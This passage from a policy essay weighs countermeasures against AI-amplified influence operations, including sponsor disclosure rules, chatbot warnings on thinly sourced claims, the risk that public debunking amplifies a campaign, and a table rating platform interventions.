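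Disclosure rules address amplifiers who take money. In the United States, many paid online political ads need a disclaimer, but federal rules don't require influencers to disclose that a campaign paid for a post on their own account. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes further gaps. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to issue binding rules on AI content in campaigns and confirmed only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. That ban doesn't cover foreign governments or private firms that run AI personas from abroad. Prosecutors can use foreign-agent and money-laundering laws only case by case. Several states require bots to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

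The European Union has gone further. Its regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, requires paid political messages to carry a label naming the sponsor, and it can cover paid influencers as well as conventional ads. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU during the three months before an election. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so legitimate parties lost a way to reach voters.

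A label is only as accurate as the information behind it. Tenet Media's commentators could have named only the investor they had heard about, who didn't exist. Creators may also ignore the rules. An investigation in *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) of campaigns that hire young creators to mass-produce ads disguised as ordinary posts found rampant violations of TikTok's policy. To catch a case like Tenet, somebody would have to check where the money came from, which is slower and more expensive than adding a label.

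### Warnings in chatbots and search

Chatbots could warn users when an answer is based on thin evidence, such as when no established outlet has reported the claim. In the Talarico case, the warning would have been most useful on the first morning, before fact-checks were widely available. It would need to be based on the number of independent publishers rather than pages, because otherwise the Pravda network could prevent the warning by copying one story across its nearly 300 sites.

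Early warnings matter more as people turn from Community Notes to chatbots. The newsletter Indicator reports that requests for notes, proposed notes and ratings all fell significantly in the three months after Grok's launch on X, though other changes could have contributed.

Too many warnings would teach people to ignore them. If every answer on an obscure subject carried a warning, and 5% of those answers supported a falsehood, as in the Manchester and Bern tests, 19 out of 20 warnings would appear on answers that didn't. True local scandals also often start with a single source, so a clumsy warning could help a guilty mayor. A simpler option is for search engines to show no AI summary when reliable sources are scarce.

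### When exposure helps the campaign

People who expose an operation can also amplify it. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with few reposts before a note often gained slightly more afterwards. When a note took more than 47 hours to appear, later views were 13.6% higher than expected without it, although likes and reposts still fell. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that notes can increase an account's likes and followers.

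A newspaper might debunk a false story for 500,000 readers when only 5,000 people have seen it. If 1% of those readers misremember the article and believe the story, it gains 5,000 believers, as many people as had seen the original. Operation Overload's emails to fact-checkers seem to have aimed for this kind of publicity. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt what is real.

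Defenders can reduce the problem by basing how much they publicize an operation on how far it has spread. For an operation in Category One or Two, investigators can pass account names to platforms and wait until the accounts are gone before telling the public. Once a story has reached several communities on several platforms, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone. But quiet removals make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a platform deleted a foreign operation or a group of inconvenient critics. Publishing a report later, with enough evidence for others to check, would help outsiders tell the difference.

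### If amplifiers aren't the bottleneck

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence above. "Speech" means the risk of silencing or burdening real people.

| Measure | Evidence of effect | Main cost or error | Easiest evasion | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by AI companies | Thin | Innocent-looking requests | Downloadable models | Low |
| Detecting coordination | Moderate | Real activists flagged | More varied agents | High if it leads to bans |
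| Identity checks and fees | Thin | Loss of privacy | Hijacked accounts | High for anonymous users |
| Slowing viral stories | Simulated only | Decisions within hours | New versions of a story | Medium |
| Banning repeat spreaders | Moderate | Uneven effects on parties | Other platforms | High |
| Community Notes | Strong, but small overall | Volunteers' time | Fake raters | Low |
| Training creators | Thin | Staff and creators' time | Amplifiers who don't care | Low |
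| Disclosing payments | Thin | Paperwork, lost ad options | False sponsors | Low to medium |
| Chatbot warnings | Thin | Needless warnings | Copied sources | Low |

If version (b) of the claim is wrong, and feeds can give a campaign a large audience without any high-reach human, then training creators, disclosing payments and banning prominent accounts would lose much of their value. Account controls would remain valuable because they would reduce the number of videos that get a first audience. Notes would still work on any post that enough raters see.

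Slowing the spread of posts could become more useful. In the earlier feed example, a video had to pass four successive tests, each with a 10% pass rate, to reach 2 million people. If the platform lowered each pass rate to 8% for new accounts, a video's chance of reaching that many people would fall by 59%. The platform wouldn't have to judge any video's content, but genuine newcomers would also find it harder to get noticed.

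Most of these measures don't work on private conversations. Raters can't attach a note to a message they never see, and there is no viral story whose spread could be slowed. The remaining options are limits on accounts and unsolicited messages, and whatever an AI company can detect in the use of its own model.

A platform that doesn't know which version of the claim is right should therefore start by acting against fake accounts and temporarily slowing spread early on, since both help whether the audience is provided by people or software. The case for banning prominent speakers depends most on version (b) being right, and bans restrict the largest amount of genuine speech, so each ban needs much stronger evidence.
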